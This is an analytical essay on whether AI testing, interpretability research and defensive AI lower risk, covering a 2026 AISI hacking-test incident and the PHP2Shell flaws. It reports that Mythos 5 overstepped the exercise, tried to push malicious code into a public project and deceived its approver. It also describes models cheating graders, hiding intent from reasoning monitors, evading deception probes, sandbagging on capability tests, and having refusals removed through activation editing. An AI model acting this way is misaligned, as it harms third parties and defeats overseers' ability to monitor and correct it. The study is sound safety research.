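The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had an accident of a different kind, because it had given the models internet access on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models in July 2026. In ten runs, models took a total of 19 actions that went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 actions and an OpenAI model for the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software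 project and to deceive the person who had to approve it, but that person refused. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of noticing, and its investigation has found no resulting harm outside the tests.

Accidents were far more common in AISI's tests than in Anthropic's. Six of the roughly 141,000 runs in Anthropic's first search were part of an incident, or about one in 23,500. At AISI the figure was one in 12, and for Mythos 5 alone it was about one in five, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI's exercise had an open internet connection and was difficult, and in some runs faulty instructions made it look impossible to solve by permitted means. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admits that it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as models improved. Whether a test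 lowers or raises risk may therefore change from one generation of models to the next.

One benefit of these accidents is that Anthropic has since added tests based on them. Its checks before release had not shown that its models would behave this badly. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The simulation deliberately provokes bad behaviour, so these rates are probably higher than in normal use. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this or better training explains the newer models' lower rates.

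Of the ways these tests can cause harm, accidents are probably the easiest to reduce. AISI now requires a justification for giving a test internet access and is building monitoring that can block a model's actions during a test. Cutting tests off from the internet completely would be safer but less realistic, because real attackers use it. AISI hopes to keep most of the realism by controlling exactly which connections a model can make. Like the "smart" airbag, this would reduce the harm without losing much of the benefit.

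### Scores as targets

Developers tend to improve whatever people measure, but whether they want a high or low score on a dangerous-capability test depends on the capability. A model that scores well at finding software flaws is worth more to customers, so a developer has a commercial reason to raise the score. A high score for helping with biological weapons brings extra obligations without attracting customers, so the developer is more likely to want a low one. It might get one by making the model safer, or by training it to do badly on that particular test.

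Testers can also advance AI by accident. They give a model tools, time and carefully worded instructions to find out the most it can do. Bengio and colleagues note that improvements in AI increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training, such as letting it use more computing power for each answer. A better method for drawing out a dangerous ability may therefore also help developers build better products.

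There is little direct evidence on the size of this effect. It is probably small at large companies, which spend far more than testers do on looking for such techniques and would soon have found most of them anyway. For those techniques, testing only saves the companies time. Testers could reduce the effect further by keeping their techniques secret, but this would make their results harder for others to check.

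### Measuring capability side effects

Researchers have been trying for several years to measure how safety work also affects capabilities. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika proposed that researchers consider their work's effect on general capabilities as well as safety, and aim to improve safety relative to capabilities. By this standard, a method that made a model both safer and much more capable would not count as clear progress.

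In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues applied a similar idea to the tests themselves. They ran dozens of language models on standard ability tests, combined each model's results into one capability score, and calculated how closely each safety test's results correlated with that score. The correlation was about 0.8 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and for ETHICS, which tests moral judgement. A company could therefore improve its results on both tests just by building a more capable model and then present this as progress on safety, which is what the title refers to.

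The correlation was strongly negative for a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, because more capable models had more of this knowledge. A dangerous-capability test is supposed to measure an ability, so the correlation is not a defect. But a developer that improves its models in general should expect them to become more dangerous in this respect unless it takes specific steps to prevent this.

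A simple calculation can separate the two kinds of progress. Let ΔS be the change in a safety score after some piece of work, ΔK the change in the capability score, and b the number of points by which the safety score usually rises for each extra point of capability. Then

specific safety gain = ΔS − b × ΔK.

Suppose that b is 2 and that a new training method raises the safety score by 8 points and the capability score by 3. The capability gain alone would account for 2 × 3 = 6 of the 8 points, so the specific safety gain is 2 points and the capability side effect is 3 points.

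The result of this calculation depends on which tests go into the capability score, and b comes from comparing different models, not from observing what a change does to one model. A high correlation also doesn't make a safety test worthless. If more capable models really are more truthful, users benefit, although safety researchers may have little to add. The correlation also doesn't show that safety research makes models more capable, because more computing power could improve both scores.

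Later results suggest that some kinds of bad behaviour don't closely follow capability. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, the rate of severely harmful actions rose from 22% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 39% for Opus 4.8 and 82% for Mythos 5, then fell to 33% for Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5 was more capable than some models that behaved better, so a developer could not have improved on its result just by waiting for a more capable model.

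Anthropic also measured the effect of safety work in a better way. It took a partly trained version of Mythos 5 and continued its training with a larger set of exercises in good behaviour. Its average score for biased reasoning fell from about 5.2 to 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the worst. The released Mythos 5, which came from the same partly trained version, scored about 4.1. Because of this shared starting point, the comparison is better evidence of cause and effect than a correlation across unrelated models. However, the two models may have differed in more than the extra exercises, and an AI system did the scoring.

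Anthropic had suspected that such exercises made its models lazier, and so less capable, but it no longer thinks they were the cause. Researchers could measure both the safety gain and the capability side effect in one experiment by also running both versions of a model on a full set of capability tests.

### Two questions about compulsory testing

Forecasters could help to estimate the total effect of all these paths. Here is a pair of conditional questions about a law that makes testing compulsory:

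1. If a qualifying US federal law is in force on 31 December 2027, what is the probability of an AI catastrophe between 1 January 2028 and 31 December 2030?
2. If no qualifying law is in force on 31 December 2027, what is the probability of an AI catastrophe in the same period?

A qualifying law requires an evaluator with no financial interest in the developer to test every AI model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations before the model's public release. The tests must cover biological weapons, attacks on computer networks and the ability to escape human control. If they find a danger, the law must forbid release until the developer has added safeguards that the evaluator accepts. An AI catastrophe is an event that kills at least 100,000 people within a year and would not have happened without an AI system's help or actions. A five-person panel, chosen before forecasting starts, decides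 by majority whether an event qualifies. If a catastrophe happens before 2028, the organisers cancel both questions.

The wording is precise, but confounding would still distort the answers, because Congress is more likely to pass such a law if AI already looks dangerous. Suppose there is a 25% chance that AI will be highly dangerous by the middle of 2027. The risk of a catastrophe is then 5% without the law, compared with 1% if AI is less dangerous, and the law would cut either risk by a fifth. Congress passes it 60% of the time if AI is highly dangerous and 10% of the time if not. The figures are invented:

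| | With the law | Without the law |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to the two questions | 2.9% | 1.5% |
| Risk if someone imposed or blocked the law from outside | 1.6% | 2.0% |

The law lowers the risk, but the correct answers make it look as if testing nearly doubles the risk. AI is highly dangerous in two-thirds of the futures with the law, compared with about an eighth of the futures without it.

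The organisers could reduce this error by asking each question twice. One version would add that, by 30 June 2027, AISI or a similar government body had reported that a model could substantially help novices make a biological weapon. The other would add that none had. If those reports were a perfect guide to the danger, the forecasts after such a report would be 4% with the law and 5% without it. With no such report, they would be 0.8% with the law and 1% without it. Both pairs would show that the law helps. The cutoff is 30 June because a law passed in the second half of 2027 can't affect reports made before July. Real reports are an imperfect guide, so some of the error would remain.

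The questions compare compulsory independent tests with whatever companies would do otherwise. Many companies already test their models voluntarily, so even good answers would not give the effect of testing itself. Forecasters should also consider that the law applies only before a public release, so a developer could still use a dangerous model inside the company without testing it. AISI warns that harm may come from models in internal use as well as from the misuse of public ones.

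### When testing lowers risk and when it raises it

Testing is most likely to lower risk if the developer has committed in advance to act on a bad or unclear result and doesn't drop other precautions because of a good one. Developers had made this commitment for the releases of 2025. The test environment must also isolate the model from outside systems, and people or software must monitor the test as it runs. Under these conditions, a test that misses many dangers can still be useful, because the developer is at least as careful with the models that pass as it would have been without the test.

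Testing is more likely to raise risk if a company or government uses a pass as permission to do something it would otherwise have thought too dangerous, such as removing filters or giving a model control of important systems. The danger is greatest if the tests detect few problems and nobody outside the company can check them. It also grows if testers keep the same precautions while models become better at causing damage, as AISI did before July 2026.

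Testing has probably lowered risk, on the evidence so far. It led several companies to add safeguards against a danger that could kill very large numbers of people, while the known accidents from testing harmed a few organisations and had causes that testers can mostly remove. The main reason for doubt is that nobody knows how much risk tests add by giving companies false assurance, because companies seldom publish what they would have done without the test. A company could collect this evidence by writing down, before each test, which precautions it would take without a result, and comparing them with those it takes after a pass.

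## Does research into how AI models work inside lower risk?

A test can show what an AI model does, but the model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Interpretability researchers look for evidence in the model's internal computations instead. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them through many layers before it produces a word. Researchers can record every activation, but it is hard to work out what the numbers mean. An automatic training process, rather than a programmer, created the rules that produce them by adjusting billions of settings until the model's output was good.

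A common tool is the probe, a simple classifier trained to detect something from the activations, such as whether the model is treating a statement as true. Researchers who know which activations go with a concept can strengthen or weaken them while the model runs, which is called steering. In mechanistic interpretability, the most ambitious branch, researchers try to work out the steps by which a model produces its behaviour.

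This knowledge might let developers find a model's hidden aims, check whether other safety methods work, and correct bad behaviour. It might also speed up AI development, give false assurance, help people remove safeguards, or lead to models that hide what researchers are looking for.

### What researchers have found by looking inside

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic test of whether people could find a model's hidden aim. The researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that graded its answers, then asked four teams to discover what was wrong with it. Three teams could examine the model's internals and training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only converse with the model and failed. But the successful teams also questioned the model and searched its training data, so the result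 doesn't show how much interpretability contributed. An aim that arose by accident might also be harder to find.

Researchers can use probes to look for one particular fault. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. The company built probes that detect the signal as the model works. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result.

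Interpretability can also help check other safety methods. For example, Anthropic's researchers have steered a Claude Sonnet model's activations to study its awareness of being tested. Nanda (2025) points out in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that simple steering worked better there than more complicated methods.

In December 2025, Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it had turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) said they would work directly on safety problems and measure their progress on today's models. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, quotes their view that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models doing long tasks in complicated settings. A large group of specialists had reached a similar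 view earlier in 2025. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) listed many problems that researchers would have to solve before the field delivered most of its practical benefits.

Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the team used to aim at a full understanding of neural networks and now favours work likely to affect safety within 18 months. One reason is that Anthropic has had to investigate serious misbehaviour by its own models, including attacks on real computer systems, and these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

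The benefits so far are therefore real but narrower than researchers once hoped. This also limits the possible harms, because a probe that detects cheating is less useful for building a more powerful model than a full explanation of how the model works.

### Does understanding models make them more powerful?

The debate began when Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, asked whether published findings could speed up AI development more than they helped to make it safe. They described three ways the research could speed up development. An insight could directly improve a model, it could inspire someone else's improvement, or interpretability tools could help engineers work faster by showing whether a model had learned something.

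They knew of no case where trying to make a network more interpretable had also made it more capable. But they found two papers on improving AI models whose authors confirmed that Anthropic's research on induction heads had been a core motivation. An induction head is a part of a language model that continues repeated patterns. If "Ada Lovelace" appears early in a text, the induction head helps the model predict "Lovelace" the next time "Ada" appears. One of the two papers introduced H3, a design meant to handle long texts with less computation than standard language models.

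H3's designers said that interpretability influenced it, which is strong evidence that it did, but there is only weak evidence that H3 made the most powerful AI systems more powerful. In a comment on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, an analysis of H3, Chan wrote that authors had credited interpretability for other advances too, but that as far as he knew none had contributed to state-of-the-art models. He added that this is only slightly reassuring. Few advances of any kind last, so each case provides little evidence, and a single lasting one could have a very large effect.

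A second example is weaker. Researchers use a method called the logit lens to read a model's provisional guess at the next word from its middle layers. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023) pointed to a paper that used a very similar method to make models run faster. But he noted that the paper doesn't cite the logit lens, so the idea may have arisen independently.

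The case that interpretability research also makes models more capable looks stronger if interpretability includes any study of what happens inside a model. Christopher Potts, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, says that close study of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates words to each other, has led to numerous fundamental improvements. He counts informal analysis guided by intuition as part of that study. But engineers who want better models would do that kind of work anyway, so many of these improvements would have happened without any safety research. Potts's examples show that understanding models can improve them, but they are poor evidence that safety research makes models more capable as a side effect.

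Hobbhahn and Chan thought there might be few known cases of interpretability improving capabilities only because it was not yet good enough to do much for anything. They thought it would become more useful for safety and capabilities together. Lucius, one of the researchers they consulted, thought people would need to understand language models well enough to write one about as good as GPT-2 by hand before they could reliably detect deception. He expected that level of insight to bring a high risk of massive capability improvements.

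If the benefits and harms grow in proportion, better interpretability will make the net effect larger without changing its direction. Researchers therefore can't tell from how advanced the field is whether it raises or lowers risk. They would need to know the ratio of benefits to harms, which nobody has measured.

Past publications are a poor guide to that ratio because a few findings have most of the influence. Suppose one finding in a hundred is important and every important finding does harm. A researcher who published 20 findings would have about an 82% chance of seeing no harm.

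### Publish, share privately or keep secret?

Hobbhahn and Chan recommended deciding case by case how widely to share findings. A researcher with a deep insight into how networks work would first show it to a few trusted people, then perhaps post it on a forum where many readers care about safety, and only later submit it to a conference. A researcher with a new probe, or another example of a known mechanism, could publish it widely. They advised caution when in doubt, because a published idea can't be taken back.

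The people consulted disagreed about how openly to share interpretability research. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would have liked a large community that shared its findings internally and promised not to use them to build more capable AI. Nanda opposed secrecy because he thought the field was important and still not very effective. He was willing to consider whether a finding would directly help someone build a more powerful model, but thought that worrying about indirect effects would paralyse researchers. Stephen Casper argued that methods that make networks easier to interpret tend to make them less capable, in which case publishing those methods does little to speed up AI. He also thought it is often better not to do work that is too dangerous to publish.

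This dispute depends heavily on how much capability progress requires understanding how models work. Hobbhahn and Chan observed that most past advances came from broad ideas and trial and error, without detailed knowledge of what networks were doing. As long as that is true, publishing does little harm, and secrecy mainly slows down safety researchers. If developers run out of improvements they can find by trial and error, the same findings will help them more.

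### Segerie's critique

Segerie, who had used interpretability in his own teaching, went further than Hobbhahn and Chan and questioned the benefits. He worked through 20 ways Nanda had suggested interpretability might help, and thought another method would work better for nearly all of them. He expected that if a company found its model was deceptive, it would find out through ordinary questioning. He also doubted that researchers could make a model safe by listing all its features and removing the dangerous ones, because a feature that represents guns may just mean that the model can recognise a gun.

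Richard Ngo replied to Segerie that this is the wrong way to judge new science, because breakthroughs open up possibilities that are very hard to imagine beforehand. That is a fair defence of doing some interpretability research, but it would justify almost any basic research. It also supports the critics as much as the supporters, since unforeseen uses can be harmful. Ngo agreed that too many junior researchers were probably choosing the subject. According to Segerie, 14 of the 16 final projects at one training course in 2023 were on interpretability. The people who did those projects might have reduced risk more by working on something else.

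He later wrote that some of his claims were out of date and that he had become more optimistic, partly because steering methods had improved. He still thought the field should have lower priority.

His warning about a "false sense of control" has held up better. He cited studies showing that most methods for highlighting the parts of an image that a network relies on produced convincing but misleading pictures. More recent work has similar problems. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, describe two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study found that both were partly right but that their methods differed too much for a direct comparison. The field has no standard way to audit such findings.

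This is good evidence that interpretability can mislead people, but an unreliable explanation raises the risk of a catastrophe only if someone relaxes another precaution because of it. According to Lan and colleagues, people responsible for safety-critical systems, such as medical AI, make little use of interpretability findings because they can't certify them. Their caution limits both the benefits of interpretability and the harm from false assurance. The danger will increase if companies start to treat an internal scan that finds no problems as grounds for releasing a model.

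### Training against a detector

Suppose a company has a probe that detects deception. It can keep the probe out of training and use it to check the finished model, or it can penalise the model during training whenever the probe raises an alarm. The penalties might make the model honest, but they might also make it deceive in a way the probe can't detect, since either change would stop the alarms.

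Segerie considered this use of interpretability particularly dangerous and quoted a warning from Eliezer Yudkowsky: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Hobbhahn and Chan compared it to leaking the answers to an exam and recommended keeping some safety tests in reserve. Nanda told them he thought researchers should try it, partly to find out whether it breaks the tools and makes a model's failures harder to see. Researchers were still arguing about the practice in 2026.

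Experiments have produced both outcomes. OpenAI researchers tried a similar method on the reasoning notes that many models write before they answer. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) reports that a second AI model could often spot cheating on programming tasks by reading these notes. When the researchers penalised the first model for notes that revealed an intention to cheat, it behaved somewhat better at first. With more training, it stopped mentioning the intention but continued to cheat at a significant rate.

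In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) used a detector that reads a model's activations to help decide which answers to reward in training. Under some conditions, the models learned to evade the detector and gave deceptive answers more than 85% of the time. But the same training method produced honest models if the detector caught enough of the lies or if training kept the model close to its original version.

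Training a model against a probe that detects deception can be worse than using the probe only for testing, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose 10% of a company's training runs produce a deceptive model, and a probe detects 80% of those with no false alarms. If the company uses the probe only to test finished models, and starts again whenever it detects deception, 2.2% of the models that pass will be deceptive. If the company trains against the probe instead, half of the deceptive models might become honest while the other half learn to evade it. Then 5% of the company's models will be deceptive, and all of them will pass. Training against the probe would have to make at least 78% of the deceptive models honest to do as well as using it only for testing.

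That comparison assumes the company would discard a model that fails. If it would release the model anyway, the reserved probe changes nothing, and 10% of the released models will be deceptive. Training against the probe would then be the better choice even if it worked only half the time. Whether a detector should stay out of training therefore depends on whether the developer has committed to act on an alarm.

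*Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, a later reply to criticisms like Segerie's, accepts that a network could in principle hide deception so well that nobody could distinguish it from harmless randomness. But it argues that networks learn their methods gradually through training, and that methods learned this way are unlikely to be disguised like a secret code. This is reasonable for ordinary training, but less so when developers use detectors in ways that make training reward evasion.

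### Can people just read what models write?

In 2023 Segerie thought developers should rely on models' written reasoning instead of their internals, because the reasoning is in English and much easier to monitor. He argued that a model would need to write things down to carry out any complicated plan, so a reader could catch it. Many leading researchers came to share some of this hope. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called written reasoning a new but fragile opportunity for safety. They warned that further training could make the reasoning less readable or less honest, and that new kinds of models might not need to reason in writing at all. They asked developers to measure how far people can still rely on written reasoning and to consider this when deciding how to train a model.

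Monitoring models' written reasoning, Segerie's best alternative to interpretability, now seems to be getting less dependable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and gives this as a reason to develop monitoring that reads activations directly. OpenAI has found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The decline of this alternative makes interpretability more valuable, even if interpretability methods haven't improved.

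### Removing safeguards

Researchers can use the same technique to strengthen or weaken a model's honesty. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this two-way control for refusals. They studied 13 chat models whose weights (the settings that training produces) anyone could download. In each, they found one pattern of activation that largely controlled whether the model refused a request. Removing the pattern made the models answer harmful requests they would otherwise have refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

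Interpretability is linked to harm much more directly here than in H3, because the researchers' own method removes the safeguard. The increase in risk may still be small, because for models with downloadable weights, interpretability mostly made it easier to remove safeguards that were already easy to remove. Anyone who can edit a model's activations can also give it a little extra training, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) note in *Misalignment or misuse?* that a tiny amount is enough to overwrite safe behaviour cheaply.

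Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are more concerned about future AI that outperforms people at nearly every mental task. If such a system has goals that its designers did not intend, it might take control from humanity. If it reliably does what its designers or users want, any of them could use it to dominate everyone else. People need control over a system to carry out a long plan with it, so the control that prevents a takeover also makes deliberate misuse possible.

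They argue that this doesn't follow from the meaning of "aligned", because a system could serve the interests of everyone who matters morally, leaving no group outside for it to harm. Alignment can also be partial. People might control a system well enough to prevent a takeover but not well enough to misuse it on a large scale. Or a little control might allow one disastrous act of misuse while hardly reducing the risk of a takeover.

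One current technique, representation engineering, uses probes to find how a model represents something like honesty or power-seeking, then inserts or changes that representation. It allows fine control in either direction. It requires access to the model's activations, so for now only the model's designers and anyone who has downloaded or stolen its weights can use it. Training from human feedback gives less direct control, but customers can use it through an ordinary paid service if the company lets them retrain its models.

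Other safety goals create the same tension. Many researchers want AI to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct its goals after it is built. But a person with bad intentions can also change those goals. A very capable system that firmly resisted misuse would also be harder to correct. Del Pinal and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they trained models to be subordinate.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that some current techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. They call the relationship between alignment and misuse a "contingent empirical question", and say the techniques may still be worth using, depending on how much each risk changes. Suppose that a technique cuts the risk of a takeover by a fifth, and that takeover and misuse can't both happen. If the original risks are 10% for takeover and 2% for misuse, the risk of takeover falls to 8%, so the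 technique lowers the total unless it raises the risk of misuse to 4% or more. If the original risks are 2% for takeover and 10% for misuse, the risk of takeover falls to only 1.6%, so the technique raises the total if it pushes the risk of misuse above 10.4%.

The two philosophers suggest looking for methods that avoid the trade-off. Robustness researchers work on keeping a model's behaviour stable when someone tries to manipulate it, without giving anyone a new way to change its goals. Researchers in AI control try to limit the damage a system could do even if its goals are bad. Social measures such as less intense competition or independent risk assessments may reduce both dangers. The philosophers also want technical papers to include a short assessment of whether a new technique would help someone misuse AI.

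### What decides the direction

Interpretability covers many kinds of work, and they need not all have the same effect on risk. Five pivotal variables matter most:

| Pivotal variable | Pushes towards lower risk | Pushes towards higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Who uses the results | Developers and auditors who look for faults | People who remove safeguards or want to seize power |
| How developers use detectors | They keep them out of training and act on alarms | They train against weak ones and trust a pass |
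| How much capability progress depends on understanding | Most progress comes from trial and error | Insight is what developers lack |
| Whether written reasoning stays readable | It becomes unreadable, so people need another way to monitor models | It stays readable, so interpretability adds little to offset its side effects |
| Which danger is greater | Takeover by AI | Misuse by people |

Work on detectors looks most likely to lower risk. A competitor would learn little from a probe for deception about how to build a stronger model, and the probe becomes more useful as written reasoning becomes harder to monitor. It could backfire mainly if the developer trains the model in a way that rewards evasion or trusts a passing result too much, and the developer can avoid both. Tools for editing a model's aims are harder to judge because their effect depends on who has access to the weights and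 on whether takeover or misuse is the greater danger.

Research that explains in depth how networks learn and compute has the most uncertain effect on risk. It has led to few known capability advances, and those seem small, but one important discovery could advance capabilities more than all of them combined. The same discovery might contribute just as much to safety. Researchers can't tell in advance which discovery that will be, but they can decide who sees a new insight first, as Hobbhahn and Chan recommended.

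## Does AI built for defence lower risk?

Defensive AI's effect on risk is easier to observe than interpretability research's, at least in software security, because people attack software every day and defenders can count some of the attacks.

A security flaw is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something the owner never intended. Someone who finds one can either report it to the program's maintainers, who write a patch to fix it, or use the flaw to break in. Attackers and defenders both have to find the flaw first, so a better search tool helps both. Publishing a patch also helps both, because attackers can learn from it that any system without the patch is still vulnerable.

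It is uncertain whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Bengio and colleagues say that AI has made existing kinds of attack faster and larger, but its effect on the number of attacks is unknown, because a recorded increase could also come from better detection. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), attackers have the advantage because they need only one weakness, while defenders have to fix them all. But the *International AI Safety Report 2025* points out that an attack usually takes several steps, and defenders can catch it at any of them. If they have an independent 20% chance of noticing each of five steps, they will catch about two-thirds of attacks.

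### Attackers first, defenders later

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when both sides invest more. Their model covers zero days, which are flaws that a program's developers and users don't know about. Suppose a program has N flaws, of which attackers find A and defenders find D, both at random. On average, defenders will also have found a share D/N of the attackers' flaws, and those are no longer zero days. Attackers can therefore expect to keep

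A × (1 − D/N).

If attackers and defenders each find 10 flaws out of 100, only one is likely to be found by both, which leaves attackers with nine that defenders missed. If each side finds 50, attackers are left with 25. If each finds 90, that number falls back to nine, and if each finds all 100, it falls to zero. Extra investment on both sides therefore helps attackers until each side finds half the flaws, and helps defenders after that.

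Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in invasions. When armies are small, the defender can't cover the whole border. Larger armies on both sides then help the invader, who can concentrate on a gap, until the armies are large enough that no gaps are left.

Better AI search tools have the same effect in the model as more investment. They help attackers until defenders can use them to find most of a program's flaws. But Garfinkel and Dafoe called the short-run effect ambiguous, because AI tools might also lead both sides to the same flaws. If each side finds 10 flaws and similar tools raise the overlap from one to six, attackers are left with four flaws to exploit instead of nine, because defenders can patch the flaws they find.

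Eric Rescorla argued that attackers seldom find the same flaws as defenders, so defenders' searches barely reduce the supply of flaws available to attackers. A 2017 RAND study later supported this, though not conclusively. If he is right and AI doesn't change how rarely they find the same flaws, better tools for everyone will mostly help attackers for a long time.

The model treats a flaw as harmless once defenders have found it. In practice, somebody must write the repair, and the owner of every affected system must install it. If only a share r of the flaws that defenders find are repaired in time, attackers keep A × (1 − rD/N):

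| Flaws each side finds, out of 100 | Left for attackers if defenders' finds are all repaired in time | If 80% are | If half are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.2 | 9.5 |
| 50 | 25 | 30 | 37.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 25.2 | 49.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 20 | 50 |

In the last column, better tools help attackers throughout. When both sides find the same number of flaws, the balance shifts towards defenders only if more than half of the flaws defenders find are repaired in time.

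The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies Garfinkel and Dafoe's reasoning to organisations with poorly maintained systems. It cites Andrew Lohn's conclusion that AI will probably increase both the amount of software to defend and its complexity. Lohn also thinks AI may help people design software with fewer flaws. Defenders reach the favourable stage only if they find flaws faster than programmers and their AI tools create new ones.

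### How faster repairs can leave systems exposed for longer

Suppose attackers and defenders learn of a flaw on the same day. Before AI, maintainers need 10 days to write a repair, owners need 20 days to install it, and attackers need 40 days to build a working attack. Defenders finish on day 30, so the systems are never exposed. With AI, writing the repair takes one day and building the attack takes two, but installation still takes 20. Defenders now finish on day 21, which leaves 19 days of exposure.

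In general,

exposure = time to write the repair + time to install it − time to build the attack,

or zero if this is negative. The result depends heavily on how quickly an owner installs repairs:

| Time to install | Exposure before AI | Exposure with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day (automatic updates) | none | none |
| 20 days | none | 19 days |
| 200 days | 170 days | 199 days |
| Never | permanent, from day 40 | permanent, from day 2 |

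Even if AI could write the repair instantly, an owner who takes 20 days to install it would still be exposed for 18. The effect of AI in this example therefore depends mainly on how quickly owners install repairs. If they can do it in a day, AI does no harm. Otherwise, it creates or lengthens the exposure.

The figures are invented, but the direction of change is real. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* says that the time available to deal with a flaw after disclosure has shrunk to days in some cases. AI can also write repairs. In a competition run by DARPA, a US defence research agency, one AI system found 77% of the flaws planted in 54 million lines of code and repaired 61%. Installation is harder to speed up, because owners have to find every copy of the program and check that the repair doesn't break anything. Attackers can use AI tools without standard quality checks, but Bengio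 and colleagues add that the lack of such checks makes it hard for defenders in critical sectors to adopt these tools.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs on about 70% of websites. In October 2026 its maintainers repaired two critical flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let an outsider take control of a web server. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) gives most of the history:

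- In 2024 a developer noticed the first signs of one of the flaws while fixing a problem from an outside audit. Nobody knew a practical way to exploit it. The security team considered several repairs, couldn't agree on one, and repeatedly stopped and restarted work.
- On 11 August 2026 a researcher at the security firm Calif reported that an outsider could exploit the flaw. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause that day.
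- On 17 October attackers began trying to exploit the flaws, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*.
- On 20 October the flaws' official identification numbers leaked, two days before the planned release of the repairs.
- On 21 October PHP published the repairs early.

AI helped find the PHP flaws. Krazit (2026) reports in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* that Calif was working in Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to security models that OpenAI does not offer to everyone.

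After the release, attackers moved at least as fast as the timing example assumes. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that the internet company Cloudflare saw thousands of attack attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the next 45 minutes, and millions by the following day. Researchers at one start-up built a working attack in less than a day.

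But hardly any attempts are known to have succeeded. The vice-president of Germany's cyber agency said officials had expected attackers to progress much faster. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no public report of a successful break-in at a real organisation by the afternoon of 26 October. A researcher recorded 35 successes, but on decoy servers he had deliberately made easy to attack. According to the security practitioner Adrian Sanabria, the publicly available attack programs apparently didn't work, while Calif and another firm kept working ones private. Building an attack therefore took one expert team less than a day and most attackers more than five days. A single figure, like the two days in the timing example, hides this variation.

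The repair also took much longer than the example's one day. The release came 71 days after Calif's report, although the PHP Foundation made the repair the top priority and people eventually worked on it around the clock. The earlier delay was even longer, which the foundation blames on the security team's decision-making and lack of resources. AI shortened that delay by showing that the danger was real.

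AI also adds to the maintainers' work. Between 1 July and mid-October, the PHP security team published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. Daubois (2026) explains in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that a team member has to read each report and try to reproduce it before the team gives a verdict. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes a wider imbalance, in which a language model can write a convincing but wrong report in seconds and an expert may need hours or days to review it.

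Installing the patches will take much longer than writing them. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* notes that PHP 8.1 and older versions get no official patch. Sanabria says PHP also runs inside old routers and office equipment, though he considers these a low risk if outsiders can't reach them. Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, reports that PHP fixed seven more critical flaws in November, including one left by an incomplete October patch.

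### Did AI lower the risk from the PHP flaws?

OpenAI says that AI found the flaws before attackers did (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). OpenAI has an interest in this account because it sells the models, and the attempts on 17 October cast some doubt on the claim. Whittaker (2026) says in *PHP had a rough week for security* that some skilled attackers must have had a head start, because they either stole details of the flaws or found them independently.

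If the attackers found the flaws independently, the defenders' search helped, because the attackers would have had the flaws anyway and the search led to a repair just in time. But if the attackers stole the details, the search gave them the means to attack. Nobody has publicly established which explanation is correct.

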